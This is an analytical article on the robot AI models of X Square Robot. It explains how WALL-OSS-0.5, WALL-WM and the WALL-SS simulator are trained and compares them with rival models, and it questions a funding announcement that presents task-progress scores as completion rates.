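Liu Yinghang of the advisory firm Scale Partners told Yicai that embodied AI would have only short-term commercial value if it stayed limited to demonstrations, marketing and research, and that the bubble would grow as valuations rose. Liu was describing the whole sector, but the concern applies to X Square Robot, whose valuation rose quickly without any published sales figures.

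If the 530 billion yuan prize and the required return in the calculation above stay the same, raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% doubles the valuation from 10 billion yuan to 20 billion. Investors could raise their estimate that much within weeks of seeing a promising new model, but it would be years before anyone could tell which estimate had been closer.

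## How the robot model learns to turn images and instructions into movement

In May 2026, a month before the funding announcement, X Square released WALL-OSS-0.5, a vision-language-action model that anyone can download. It is the company's best-documented model, so outsiders can learn the most from it about the technology behind the valuation. X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the design, the training data and several experiments that compare the company's choices with alternatives.

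X Square introduced WALL-A in 2024 and an open model, WALL-OSS, in September 2025. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how WALL-OSS was trained in stages. The researchers first trained a vision-language model (VLM) to answer questions about robot scenes and predict coarse codes for movements. They then dropped the codes and trained the model to produce smooth movements, at first leaving the VLM unchanged and later training everything together. WALL-OSS-0.5 starts from the same VLM but learns to predict the codes, produce smooth movements and answer questions about images in a single stage.

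### From an instruction to one second of movement

Suppose someone asks a two-armed robot to put a cup on a plate. The robot passes the model its current camera images, the instruction and a reading of its own position. These go into Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Alibaba's cloud arm is also an investor in X Square. The VLM splits the input into tokens, small units such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets tokens draw information from one another, so the token for "cup" can take in information about where the cup is in the image.

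X Square added a smaller network, the action expert, beside the VLM, bringing the total to just over 4 billion parameters. The action expert has its own tokens, one for each time step of the coming movement, which start as random noise. These tokens attend to the VLM's tokens in every layer, and over ten rounds the action expert turns the noise into a movement that fits the scene and the instruction.

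The result covers the next second and consists of 26 numbers per time step. Each arm uses ten: three for the gripper's position, six for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The other six set the speed of the robot's base (three), the height of its lift (one) and the direction of its head (two). A robot that accepts 20 commands a second would receive 20 rows of 26 numbers, or 520 in all.

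The six-number format has no jumps between nearby orientations, which makes it easier for a network to learn than three angles, though three would be enough to describe an orientation. When a gripper turns from 359 degrees to 0, it barely moves, but the number changes by 359. Arm positions are relative to where the gripper is now, so "5 cm forward" means the same thing anywhere on the table.

The model produces a new movement about 15 times a second when it uses three cameras and runs on a single RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. With smaller images, the rate rises to 21 times a second. This lets the robot replace its plan within a fraction of a second.

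The *Wall-OSS-0.5* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, includes a short example program. The user gives the model two camera images, the arm's position and the instruction "pick up the cup", and the model returns the block of numbers. The user also has to choose one of more than 50 ready-made configurations for particular robots and datasets, because the same number can represent different distances on different robots.

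### Why the VLM needs two kinds of training

During training, the model makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong it was. The training program then calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. Together, these values form the gradient, which the program uses to adjust all the parameters slightly before the next example.

The obvious loss for a robot compares the smooth movement from the action expert with a recorded one. This trains the action expert well, but X Square found that after the early stage of training, it accounts for only about 5% of the adjustment to the VLM's parameters. The company says this figure comes from an analysis of the gradients, which the report does not include.

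A VLM trained on web images can recognise a cup, but that training did not require it to track the distance between a gripper and the cup's handle. If the VLM hardly changes during robot training, the action expert receives a description of the scene that lacks much of the information it needs.

Developers can also convert movements into tokens and train the VLM to predict them one after another, as it learned to predict words. This changes the VLM strongly because it was built to predict tokens. But each token comes from a fixed list, so the movement is rounded, and generating tokens one at a time is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) reports that an earlier model of this kind needed about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement. The paper is by researchers at Physical Intelligence, the American company that makes the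 π series of robot models and is one of X Square's main technical rivals.

WALL-OSS-0.5 uses both methods in training and only the smooth one on the robot. The VLM predicts action tokens while the action expert learns to generate the same movement as exact numbers. The model hides each version from the other, so the action expert cannot come to depend on tokens that will be missing when the robot is running. X Square combines three losses:

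L = L_flow + 0.01·L_action + 0.01·L_multimodal

L_flow measures how far the smooth movement is from the recorded one. L_action measures how badly the VLM predicts the action tokens. If the VLM gives the correct token probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%. L_multimodal applies the same penalty to written answers about images, to preserve what the VLM has already learned about objects and language.

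X Square uses the factor of 0.01 because it found L_flow to be roughly a hundred times smaller than the other two terms. In a hypothetical case where L_flow is 0.03 and L_action is 3, the weighting would reduce L_action to 0.03 as well. Without it, training would mostly improve token prediction and do little to improve the robot's movements.

X Square calls the method gradient-bridged co-training. The "bridge" is L_action. According to the company, its gradient points partly in the same direction as L_flow's, so a VLM that gets better at predicting action tokens also becomes more useful to the action expert. The gradient of L_multimodal is nearly at a right angle to the movement gradients, so training on image questions does little to undo what the VLM learns about movement.

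### Flow matching

There may be two good ways to pick up a cup, from the left or from the right. A network that learns to output a single best guess tends towards the average of the two, which would send the gripper straight into the cup. Flow matching avoids this by starting from random noise, so one sample may lead to a grasp from the left and another to a grasp from the right.

For each training example, the program takes a recorded movement A and some random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

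A^τ = τA + (1−τ)ε

As τ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from pure noise to the recorded movement, at a constant velocity of A − ε. The network takes the mixture, the value of τ and the VLM's information about the scene as input, and outputs f, its estimate of that velocity.

On a real robot, the action expert has no recorded movement to aim for, so it starts from noise and produces a movement in ten steps. At each step, it estimates the velocity and adds a tenth of it to the current value. If the movement were a single number, with noise of −1 and a correct value of 4, the velocity would be 5, and ten steps of 0.5 would lead from −1 to 4.

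Most developers use the squared error in the velocity, ‖f − (A − ε)‖², as the loss. X Square instead uses the estimated velocity to jump to the end of the line, which gives a recovered movement Â, and compares that with the recording:

Â = A^τ + (1−τ)f

Loss = ‖Â − A‖²

Substituting the formula for A^τ shows what this changes:

Â − A = τA + (1−τ)ε + (1−τ)f − A

Since τA − A equals −(1−τ)A, every term contains the factor (1−τ):

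Â − A = (1−τ)[f − (A − ε)]

The new loss is therefore the ordinary velocity loss multiplied by (1−τ)². In the single-number example, suppose the network estimates a velocity of 6 instead of 5:

| τ | Noisy input | Recovered movement (correct: 4) | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The same mistake counts 81 times as much when the input is mostly noise. X Square also trains on noisy inputs more often, because it draws τ from a skewed distribution, borrowed from Physical Intelligence's π0, in which about 65% of values are below 0.5.

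The company reasons that robot movements are smooth, so the overall path matters most in an arm movement, whereas fine detail carries much of the meaning in a photograph. The network has to work out that path while its input is still mostly noise.

X Square tested the two losses in LIBERO, a simulator with standard tasks for robot arms, and kept everything else the same. The velocity loss was slightly ahead after 10,000 training steps, but its success rate never rose above 90.3% in 35,000 steps. The new loss reached 95.8% at 20,000 steps and peaked at 96.5% at 25,000. From 20,000 steps on, its lowest score (92.5%) was higher than the best score with the velocity loss. The company reports no repeat runs and did not report comparing the two losses on real robots, so the size of the gain on real robots is unknown.

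### A vocabulary for movement

The simplest way to turn a movement into tokens is to divide the range of each number into intervals and give each interval a token. At 20 steps per second, one second of movement would then take 520 tokens, most of them nearly the same as those for the previous step.

Physical Intelligence's FAST tokenizer shortens the sequence with a technique also used in JPEG compression. It describes each movement curve as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds the result and merges common combinations into single tokens. FAST applies fixed rules to the shape of the movement alone, without information about what the robot is doing.

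X Square replaced it with a tokenizer that is a trained network. An encoder compresses the movement and looks up the closest entry in a list called a codebook. A second codebook then approximates what the first one missed, and so on. For example, if the value were 7.3, a first codebook containing 0, 5 and 10 would give 5, leaving 2.3, and a second codebook containing −2, 0 and 2 would give 2. The first code captures the rough motion and the later ones refine it.

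X Square trains the tokenizer to reproduce movements, to match its codes to the VLM's features for the camera images from the same moment, and to predict the features of the next image. This should give similar codes to movements that do similar things, which would make the tokens more informative for the VLM.

In *X-Tokenizer*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related tokenizer from the company in more detail. It condenses 64 time steps into 16 segments with four codes each, and they trained it on 2.4 million recordings from 17 kinds of robot arm. The training on images makes it less accurate at reproducing movements. Its error is about 17% higher than FAST's and twice that of a version trained mainly to reproduce them. But the robot never executes the tokens, so their accuracy matters less than what the VLM learns by predicting them.

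In two experiments on real robots, the learned tokenizer scored higher than FAST, but by different margins. In the WALL-OSS-0.5 report, X Square Robot changed only the tokenizer and tested four tasks. Average task progress was 48.1 with the learned tokenizer and 29.3 with FAST. Kang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on seven tasks using the older WALL-OSS design, and the learned tokenizer scored 77.4 to FAST's 73.0. They ran only ten attempts per task, so the small gap could be due to chance. Their version with layered codes but no training on images scored 69.1, below FAST, which suggests that any benefit comes from training on images.

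### What the model trains on

The model trains mainly on trajectories, which are robot recordings that pair camera images with the movements the robot made. Each epoch, or round of training, uses more than a million trajectories from over 20 types of robot. About 60% are X Square's own, including some from a device that records movements without a robot, and about 40% come from ten public datasets.

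These sources need a lot of cleaning before they can be combined. One dataset may record joint angles and another the position of the gripper, or a larger gripper value may mean "open" in one and "closed" in the other. X Square converts everything to one format and matches video frames to movements by their timestamps. It also removes moments when the robot stands still, because these teach the model to pause for no reason.

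Some tasks have far more recordings than others, so X Square makes each group of recordings' share of the training proportional to the square root of its size. This is a compromise between sampling in proportion to size, which would let the common tasks take up nearly all of the training, and giving every task an equal share, which would repeat the few recordings of rare tasks over and over.

If one group has 10,000 recordings, another has 100, and the epoch has room for 1,100, proportional sampling would draw about 1,089 from the large group and 11 from the small one. X Square's method samples in proportion to the square roots of the group sizes, which are 100 and 10, so it would draw 1,000 and 100. The small group would then supply about nine times as many recordings as under proportional sampling. X Square also caps the size of each group, which further limits the largest ones.

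The training mix also includes 90 million image-text samples, which make up one batch in ten. Of these, 78 million come from public datasets. X Square generated the other 12 million from its robot recordings, with questions such as where an object is or what the robot should do next. It added these after trial runs in which learning action tokens made the VLM worse at understanding robot scenes.

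The vision-language model still lost some general ability during robot training. Its score on RealWorld VQA, a test with questions about everyday photographs, fell from 59.2% to 44.2%, and its score on a second general test fell from 38.3% to 32.8%. It improved at skills that a robot needs more. Its score rose from 9.0% to 30.8% at locating objects in the robot's view, on a test that X Square built from its own recordings, and from 4.0% to 15.0% at choosing where to put things. This is a sensible trade for a robot, but the company overstates the result when it says the model keeps its broad vision-language ability.

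X Square says it will keep releasing model weights, training code and evaluation tools, but does not mention its own recordings. Competitors can copy the training method from the report, so the recordings are probably harder to replace and worth more to investors.

### Testing joint training

X Square's most important experiment compares four ways of training the same model. The company trained each version from the ordinary VLM for 70,000 steps, then tested it on five real-robot tasks. An earlier version of the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, on the company's website, adds that image-text data made up a quarter of the training mix and that the two-stage version switched to joint training for only the last 10,000 steps.

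| Training method | VLM predicts action tokens | L_flow changes the VLM | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Yes | Yes | 57.0 |
| Two stages | Yes | Only in the last 10,000 steps | 49.6 |
| No action tokens | No | Yes | 36.6 |
| Blocked gradient | Yes | No | 31.9 |

In two-stage training, letting L_flow change the VLM for only the last seventh of training closed about 70% of the gap between blocked and joint training. If L_flow does supply only about 5% of the adjustment to the VLM, that small share has a large effect.

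Action tokens also helped when X Square fine-tuned the finished model. They raised task progress from 63 to 82 on one task and from 62.2 to 74.0 on a set of five tasks, compared with fine-tuning on L_flow alone.

Joint training scored 25 points higher than blocked training, a large gap, and was ahead on all five tasks. But the company appears to have trained each version only once, and scores like these vary a lot. During the main training of WALL-OSS-0.5, progress on a block-sorting task went from 87.5 to 51.5 and then to 96 in successive tests. X Square also concludes that all three losses are necessary, although all four versions include L_multimodal.

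### The case for protecting the VLM

Physical Intelligence, by contrast, blocks the gradient from the action expert to the VLM in its models, a technique it calls knowledge insulation. The action expert can use all the VLM's information about the scene, but its training errors do not change the VLM's weights.

Driess and colleagues give a good reason for blocking the gradient from the action expert to the VLM. The action expert starts with random parameters, so at first its gradient contains little useful information about how the VLM should change. Letting it through can damage what the VLM learned from a huge amount of web data, including its grasp of language. In one of their examples, a robot running the older π0, which doesn't block the gradient, was told to clear away a spoon but picked up a piece of rubbish instead. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model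 to perform about as well at clearing a table.

The researchers still train the VLM on action tokens, and they consider blocking sensible only with that training. When they froze the VLM completely, the robot scored 0% on some tasks.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) keeps this approach for Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model because predicting tokens gives the VLM a more stable training signal. *LabVLA* (2026) uses it in a model for laboratory robots so that the VLM can still follow instructions and recognise rare instruments.

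The two companies' results conflict less than their choices suggest. Driess and colleagues found that a model trained with an unblocked gradient had trouble following instructions when putting items in a drawer. But unblocked training also did well in one of their table-clearing tests, and such models could follow instructions well if their training included image-text data, as WALL-OSS-0.5's does.

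X Square's comparison has an obvious weakness, since the company tested a rival's method in its own system and on tasks it chose itself. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, provide a more independent test. The team, from NVIDIA, Princeton and Stanford, trained models with and without action tokens and with the gradient blocked or unblocked. They tested them on simulated driving and on simulated robot arms, using a reimplementation of π0.5 and another model called MolmoAct2. The scores below are the percentage of the route or task completed:

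| Test | Tokens, blocked | Tokens, unblocked | No tokens, blocked | No tokens, unblocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60.0 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Robot arm, π0.5 | 19.5 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 36.5 |

Unblocking the gradient helped in every case, which supports X Square's choice. But the advantage depended on the order of training. When Hancock and colleagues trained the VLM on tokens first and added the action expert later, blocking the gradient made almost no difference to driving (64.8 against 64.6). They trained each version only once and did not use physical robots.

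The results for action tokens are less favourable to X Square. Both robot-arm models did best with an unblocked gradient and no tokens, whereas removing the tokens lowered the score of X Square's model by 20 points. The tokenizer may explain the difference, because Hancock and colleagues used FAST for the arms and X Square used its own. The seven-task comparison by Kang and colleagues also included WALL-OSS with its original flow-matching output and no added tokenizer, and the learned tokenizer had the best average of the four versions. That result fits the explanation, but the support is weak because there were only ten attempts per task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, lists the best choice of tokenizer among the field's open questions.

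### Limits of the design

X Square Robot has tested the method only with a 3-billion-parameter VLM and warns that the three losses may interact differently in a larger one. Developers usually expect larger models to perform better, so the company may need to use one, and it has not yet shown that its method works at that size.

WALL-OSS-0.5 also uses only current observations and has no memory of earlier ones. If a robot has to put one spoonful of sugar into a cup of coffee, the scene may look the same before and after, so the model may be unable to tell whether the sugar is already in. X Square expects this to limit the model on long tasks. π0.7, which came out a month earlier, takes in a history of video frames.

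The format of 26 numbers per time step is also fixed. It has one number for each gripper, which is enough to open and close it but not to control a hand with separate fingers. To use such a hand, X Square would have to change the format and adapt the tokenizer and the rest of the training process.

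## Models that also predict what happens next

The vision-language model inside WALL-OSS-0.5 learned from still images and text. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that a VLA built this way learns about physics only from the robot movements in its training data. Recording these movements is slow and expensive. Ordinary video is plentiful, and a network that learns to continue a video has to learn some physics, such as that a cup falls when a hand lets go of it.

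World action models (WAMs) are an attempt to use that knowledge. Developers usually take a video generator, train it further on robot recordings and add a part that outputs movements. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the most common version as a formula:

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) · p(a | o, l, v) dv

Here o is the current camera image, l the instruction, v a video of the next few moments and a the robot's movement. The first factor is the probability of a particular future, and the second is the probability of a movement given that future. The integral sums over all possible futures, but in practice the model generates one. For example, if the instruction is to put a cup on a plate, the model generates a short video of the gripper carrying the cup there, then computes the movement that would produce what the video shows.

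### Cutting a task into events

On 29 May, X Square Robot (2026) announced the open-source release of its world action model, WALL-WM. In the paper *WALL-WM*, published on 1 June, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) object to how most robot models divide up time.

WALL-OSS-0.5 outputs movement in fixed-length blocks of one second, called chunks. Chunks are convenient because every training example has the same size, but a chunk can end halfway through a grasp or combine the end of one action with the start of the next. The instruction usually describes the whole task, so it does not specify which part belongs in the current chunk. Li and colleagues argue that the model then learns short-term links between images and movements, which can overwrite the more general knowledge it started with.

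These models train on events, which are stretches of behaviour such as reaching, grasping or lifting. An event lasts until the robot starts doing something else. Each event has its own caption, so the caption, video and movement cover the same interval.

Suppose a robot's left gripper hands a cup to its right gripper in five seconds (the timings are invented):

| Time (seconds) | Event | One-second chunks involved |
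|---|---|---|
| 0–1.4 | Left gripper reaches for the cup | 1 and 2 |
| 1.4–1.9 | Left gripper closes on the cup | 2 |
| 1.9–3.6 | Left arm carries the cup to the middle | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 3.6–4.2 | Right gripper closes on the cup | 4 and 5 |
| 4.2–5.0 | Left gripper opens and withdraws | 5 |

Chunk 2 contains parts of three events, and chunk 4 ends while the right gripper is still closing. If the instruction for all five chunks is "pass the cup to the other gripper", the model can't determine which gripper should open when both hold the cup, because the image would look the same if the cup were going the other way. The caption "left gripper opens and withdraws" specifies which one. A few earlier video frames would also show which way the cup is going, and Li and colleagues accept that adding history makes chunks workable.

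Event mode also has a drawback, because the robot carries out the whole event before the model receives new images. If the cup slips at 2.0 seconds, the model can't respond until 3.6, whereas a chunk-based model would get new images by 3.0. Li and colleagues also concede that fixed chunks may achieve good performance sooner when a robot has only a few tasks, unchanging instructions and little training data.

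### How WALL-WM works

The model learns this probability distribution:

p(V_e, a_e | V_0, s, c_e)

- V_e is the future video of the event from all the cameras.
- a_e is the path of the grippers during the event.
- V_0 is the current image from each camera.
- s is the robot's current position.
- c_e is the caption of the event.

The vertical bar means "given". For the third event in the table, the model takes the current images, the position of the arms and a caption such as "carry the cup to the middle", and generates 1.7 seconds of video and matching movement. The output for the grasp before it would last half a second. Both the video and the movement start as noise, which the model refines by flow matching, as WALL-OSS-0.5 does for movements alone.

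The video part comes from Wan, Alibaba's family of open video generators. X Square first trained it to predict the rest of an event from the current images and the caption. The company hid the caption in 10% of training steps for short events and up to 90% for long ones, so the model also had to learn to predict from the images alone.

X Square then froze the video model and trained a new action model beside it. Each layer of the action model takes features from the matching video layer as input, but nothing passes back to the video model. With WALL-OSS-0.5, released the same month, the company had argued for the opposite approach, in which errors in movement change the VLM. The two choices are compatible because X Square had already trained this video model on robot scenes before freezing it.

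The action model uses the video features from step 45 of a 50-step schedule, when the video is still partly noise. According to Li and colleagues, very noisy features may not match the event, and almost clean ones contain too little structure to guide the movement.

Wan generates video from one viewpoint, but the robot has three cameras, one with a wide view and one on each wrist. X Square added attention layers that let images from the same moment exchange information. The new layers' output starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like Wan and gradually learns to combine the views. During training, a geometric mask allows two image patches to exchange information only if both cameras could be viewing the same point in space. The company drops the mask when the robot runs, so the model does not need each camera's exact position. The May announcement also describes hiding part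 of one camera's view so the model has to reconstruct it from the others, but the paper's main training recipe leaves this off.

WALL-WM has two modes. In event mode, a person, a software agent or a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B VLM writes the caption for the next event. The VLM also estimates how much of the current event remains. Unified mode produces ordinary fixed-length chunks from an overall instruction and some recent frames. In this mode, a VLM can also supply a short series of internal vectors that represent its reasoning about the task. X Square's Staircase Decoding method computes these vectors in parallel because writing the reasoning out word by word would be too slow.

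Generating video takes a lot of computation, so the company trained a version of the model that needs far fewer refinement steps and reduced its numerical precision. It reports that the model runs at 10 updates a second with these changes.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues first tested the video predictions on 250 tasks held back from the company's own data. WALL-WM scored higher than the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2, the model it started from, on realistic interaction between robot and objects (0.434 against 0.226) and on following instructions (0.391 against 0.298). Its image quality was slightly lower (0.503 against 0.527). Wan2.2 had not had the same robot training, so the comparison does little to show whether events are better than chunks.

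The main tests used the company's two-armed tabletop robots. The rivals were π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and two other world action models, NVIDIA's DreamZero and LingBot-VA from the Chinese robotics company Robbyant. All received the same instructions, camera views and scoring rules. Li and colleagues also trained a version of WALL-WM from scratch on the robot tasks, with fixed chunks and no event pretraining. The figures are average task progress out of 100:

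| Group of tasks | π0.5 | LingBot-VA | DreamZero | WALL-WM from scratch | WALL-WM, event mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday handling (7 tasks) | 55.6 | 29.7 | 40.0 | 63.0 | 75.9 |
| Reasoning (5) | 56.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 59.5 | 71.6 |
| Fine handling (2) | 15.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| Cluttered table, changing instructions (4) | 24.0 | Not tested | 28.5 | 18.5 | 53.8 |

WALL-WM in event mode had the best average in every group. But the version trained from scratch, without event pretraining, also beat all three rivals in three of the four groups. Much of the lead over the rivals therefore probably comes from training on the company's own robots and tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and say that giving every model the same instructions and scoring rules can't fully remove it. They also note that the models did not all receive the same amount of tuning.

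The cluttered table gives the best evidence for the event-trained system. Event mode scored almost three times as high there as the version trained from scratch, which did worse than π0.5 and DreamZero. Events made hardly any difference in the fine-handling group, where knowing which event comes next doesn't help much if the gripper is a few millimetres off. In one of the group's two tasks, the left gripper picks up a cable and hands it to the right one, which plugs it in. Both versions of WALL-WM scored 42. The first grasp earns 30 points and a completed hand-over 60, so on average the robot got only partway through the hand-over.

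Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of events. Li and colleagues ran a pretrained model with fixed chunks and removed the attention between cameras. It scored 32.6 on the reasoning tasks, against 71.6 for event mode, and 22.0 on the cluttered table, against 53.8. On pressing three buttons in a given order, it scored 0 and event mode scored 64.

According to the paper, this comparison changes two things at once, so the cameras may account for part of the gap. Event mode also had a 9-billion-parameter VLM that supplied its next instruction, which helps a lot when a task requires remembering the order of buttons. WALL-WM's unified mode can accept a new instruction for every chunk, so X Square could have given a chunk-based version the same help, but the published robot scores don't include that test. The scores support the complete system of event training, linked cameras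 and a separate planner, but don't show how much of the gain comes from events.

### WALL-B and the World Unified Model

WALL-B matters more to the business than WALL-WM, because X Square chose it for its robots in people's homes. Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Launches First World Unified Model* reported in April that the first WALL-B robots would go into homes within a month. Robots in an earlier household project used a different model, WALL-AS.

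X Square calls WALL-B's design the World Unified Model and says it combines vision, language, action and physical prediction in one network. Yu adds in *NEWS WRAP* that the model is supposed to have a "world view" of its physical surroundings and to improve through its own interactions with them. The June funding release, carried by the news agency AAP, contrasts WALL-B with modular VLA systems.

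If a single network has to predict both a cup slipping and the movement that prevents it, training on one task may improve the other. But one kind of data could also dominate the training, or short-term movement patterns could overwrite what the model had learned about the world, as Li and colleagues warn.

X Square does not appear to have published a technical report on WALL-B, so its size, training data, losses and test conditions are unknown. Outsiders can examine the company's open models, but not this one, which it uses in its deployments. The open models are not adequate substitutes. WALL-OSS-0.5 does not predict video, and WALL-WM, released a month after WALL-B, trains its video part first and then freezes it while training its action part. The published research makes it plausible that the company could build something like WALL-B, but it is not evidence that WALL-B works as described.

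### WALL-SS, a simulator for testing robot models

*WALL-SS* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 28 August 2026), also from X Square, describes a model that takes a planned movement and generates video of what would happen if the robot carried it out. A robot model can then "act" inside the generated video. It outputs a movement, WALL-SS generates the resulting camera images, and the robot model uses those to choose its next movement.

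Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Comparing them on real robots takes hours of resetting tables and picking up dropped objects. A good simulator could save a robot company much of that time by letting developers discard the weak checkpoints before testing the rest on robots.

WALL-SS generates each short clip first as a rough outline and then in increasing detail. It stores recent clips in fine detail and older ones only in outline, so its memory use doesn't keep growing as the video gets longer. The researchers tested videos up to a minute long.

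If a model trains only on successful recordings, in which a cup rises almost every time a gripper closes, it learns that closing the gripper makes the cup rise. It may then show a cup jumping into a gripper that never touched it. X Square therefore included failures and corrections. In some recordings, the robot makes a mistake, and an operator then returns it to roughly where it was just before and steers it through the correct movement. The scene is nearly the same in both attempts, so only the movement can explain the different outcomes.

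To check the WALL-SS simulator, the researchers ran five WALL-WM checkpoints on six tasks, with 20 starting positions per task, both in simulation and on a real robot. The outcomes agreed in 527 of the 600 pairs, or 88%. When two checkpoints differed on the real robot, WALL-SS ranked them correctly 89% of the time, and it identified the best checkpoint on four of the six tasks. It slightly overestimated performance, turning 45 of 332 real failures into successes, and overestimated progress most when one object had to go into another. WALL-SS is therefore useful for rejecting poor checkpoints but less reliable for judging whether a robot can plug in a cable. All five checkpoints came from one model family, so the results may not apply to models that move robots very differently.

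WALL-SS can also control a robot. Its average progress on seven tasks was 69.1, against 49.6 for π0.5, 44.1 for DreamZero and 34.0 for LingBot-VA. The other three models' averages are identical to those in the WALL-WM paper for the same tasks, so X Square seems to have reused the earlier scores. The comparison leaves out WALL-WM, whose average on those tasks works out to 81.0. WALL-SS is therefore more useful to the company as a test bench than as a controller.

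### Do world action models generalize better?

*OpenWAM* (2026) found that WAMs and VLAs had similar overall success rates across its benchmarks, but WAMs did better than VLAs on tests that resembled their training and worse on tests that didn't. The project's own WAM followed the same pattern against the three strongest VLAs. Supporters of WAMs expect the reverse, that knowledge from video will help most in unfamiliar situations. *OpenWAM* also concludes that enough varied pretraining data can make up for either weakness, which suggests that the choice between the two types may matter less than the data.

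*Beyond Task Success* (2026) is more favourable to WAMs. It examined how robots behaved as well as whether they succeeded, and found that WAMs often made more progress with the right object and disturbed other objects less. This matters in a home, where a robot fetching a cup shouldn't knock over a vase. But the study covered only simulations and existing public models. Because those models differ in many other ways, the study can't show that predicting the future caused the better behaviour.

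X Square's own results don't settle the question either. WALL-WM beat the VLA π0.5 in all four groups of tasks, but the other two world action models lost to π0.5 by wide margins on everyday handling and reasoning, so being a world action model doesn't by itself explain WALL-WM's lead.

### Does the robot need to imagine the future while it acts?

Predicting video might help by teaching the model physics during training, or by giving the robot a useful forecast while it acts. Only forecasting requires the robot to generate video as it works, which takes time.

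Yuan and colleagues tested separately whether predicting video helps during training and when the model runs. They built several versions of a 6-billion-parameter model on Wan2.2. One predicted future video before choosing a movement. Another, Fast-WAM, learned to predict video in training but skipped this step when running. A third had the same design as Fast-WAM but was not trained to predict video. On two simulated benchmarks, skipping the prediction step barely lowered scores, while leaving out the video training lowered them by 4 to 8 points. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to compute a movement, compared with 810 for the version that predicted video first.

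In November, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, repeated the comparison with the same video model but tested it on tasks and in places that were not in the training data. The results were completely different:

| Test | Success when generating the future | Success when skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, simulated (Yuan and colleagues) | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| LIBERO, simulated (Yuan and colleagues) | 98.0% | 97.6% |
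| Unseen tasks, simulated (Kapoor and colleagues) | 96.7% | 9.2% |
| Unseen tasks, real robot (Kapoor and colleagues) | 80.0% | 13.3% |

The two studies' results are consistent. Yuan and colleagues trained and tested on the same benchmarks, and even RoboTwin's randomized scenes had counterparts in the training data. When Kapoor and colleagues trained on LIBERO, they also found a gap of only about one point on the standard tests, but it widened when they changed the objects, positions or instructions. A robot probably doesn't need the forecast to repeat familiar tasks but may need it to work in a new kitchen, although the evidence for the largest gap comes from six tasks with 20 trials each.

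Kapoor and colleagues also propose a compromise. A flow-matching model turns each sample of noise into a particular future, so they trained theirs to run in both directions. During training, it converts the real future back into noise and takes a single step forward again, and the action model learns from the features of that step. On the robot, the model draws new noise and takes one step, without completing the video. The robot succeeded almost as often as with full generation, in about a sixth of the time.

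WALL-WM also doesn't finish generating the video, because its action model uses a prediction of the future that is still partly noisy. That seems sensible for a company that wants its robots to work in unfamiliar homes, but X Square has not published a comparison with a version that skips the prediction altogether.

Its reliance on Wan is more contentious. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that video generators made for digital content are a poor basis for robots because they learn to reproduce appearance more than physical structure, run slowly, and process a whole clip at once, whereas a robot never has access to later frames. The Robbyant team instead trained LingBot-VA 2.0 from scratch for robot control. The model predicts the next moments while the robot is moving and corrects the prediction with each new camera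 image.

Li and colleagues defend Wan on practical grounds, arguing that developers have trained video generators like it on far more video than any alternative starting point. Starting from Wan also saves X Square the cost of that training. The WALL-WM experiments can't show which approach is better, because they used the first LingBot-VA, which was itself an adapted video generator.

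## How well the models do on real robots

In its June funding announcement, X Square Robot said that WALL-OSS-0.5 had "achieved over 80% autonomous completion on four of 17 real-robot tasks" without further training. Most readers would take this to mean the robot finished each of the four tasks in more than 80% of its attempts.

The scores behind the claim measure task progress, not completion. For the technical report on the model, X Square Robot gave the robot ten trials at each task and awarded up to 10 points per trial for the steps it completed, giving a task-progress score out of 100. When X Square Robot (2026) released the model on 28 May, it correctly described the four results as task-progress scores above 80. A month later, the announcement that included the valuation described the same results as task completion.

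### What 80 points of progress can mean

One of the four tasks is to pick up a slack rope with both arms and pull it tight. Approaching the rope and grasping it earn 8 of the 10 points, and pulling it tight earns the last 2. The robot scored 82, which could come from very different sets of trials:

| | Completed trials | Other trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible completions | 1 (10 points) | 9 in which the robot grasps the rope but doesn't tighten it (8 points each) | 82 |
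| Most possible completions | 8 (80 points) | 1 in which one hand reaches the rope (2 points), 1 with no points | 82 |

The technical report defines success rate as the share of trials in which the robot completes every step, but its results tables give only progress. The robot could therefore have completed the rope task in anywhere from one to eight trials.

The robot completed at most eight trials, because nine would be worth 90 points. The same limit applies to the ring-stacking task, which scored 86. The completion rate was therefore at most 80% on each task, so the announcement's "over 80%" is wrong for both if completion means finishing the task.

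Results were better on the other two tasks. Block sorting scored 100, so the robot sorted all five blocks in all ten trials. Fruit sorting scored 96. Given how the points are divided, the robot most likely put the fruit in the right tray every time but lost 1 point in each of four trials because the arm didn't move back afterwards. The success rate would then be 60% by the company's strict definition, even though the robot would have sorted the fruit correctly in all ten trials.

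### The other 13 tasks

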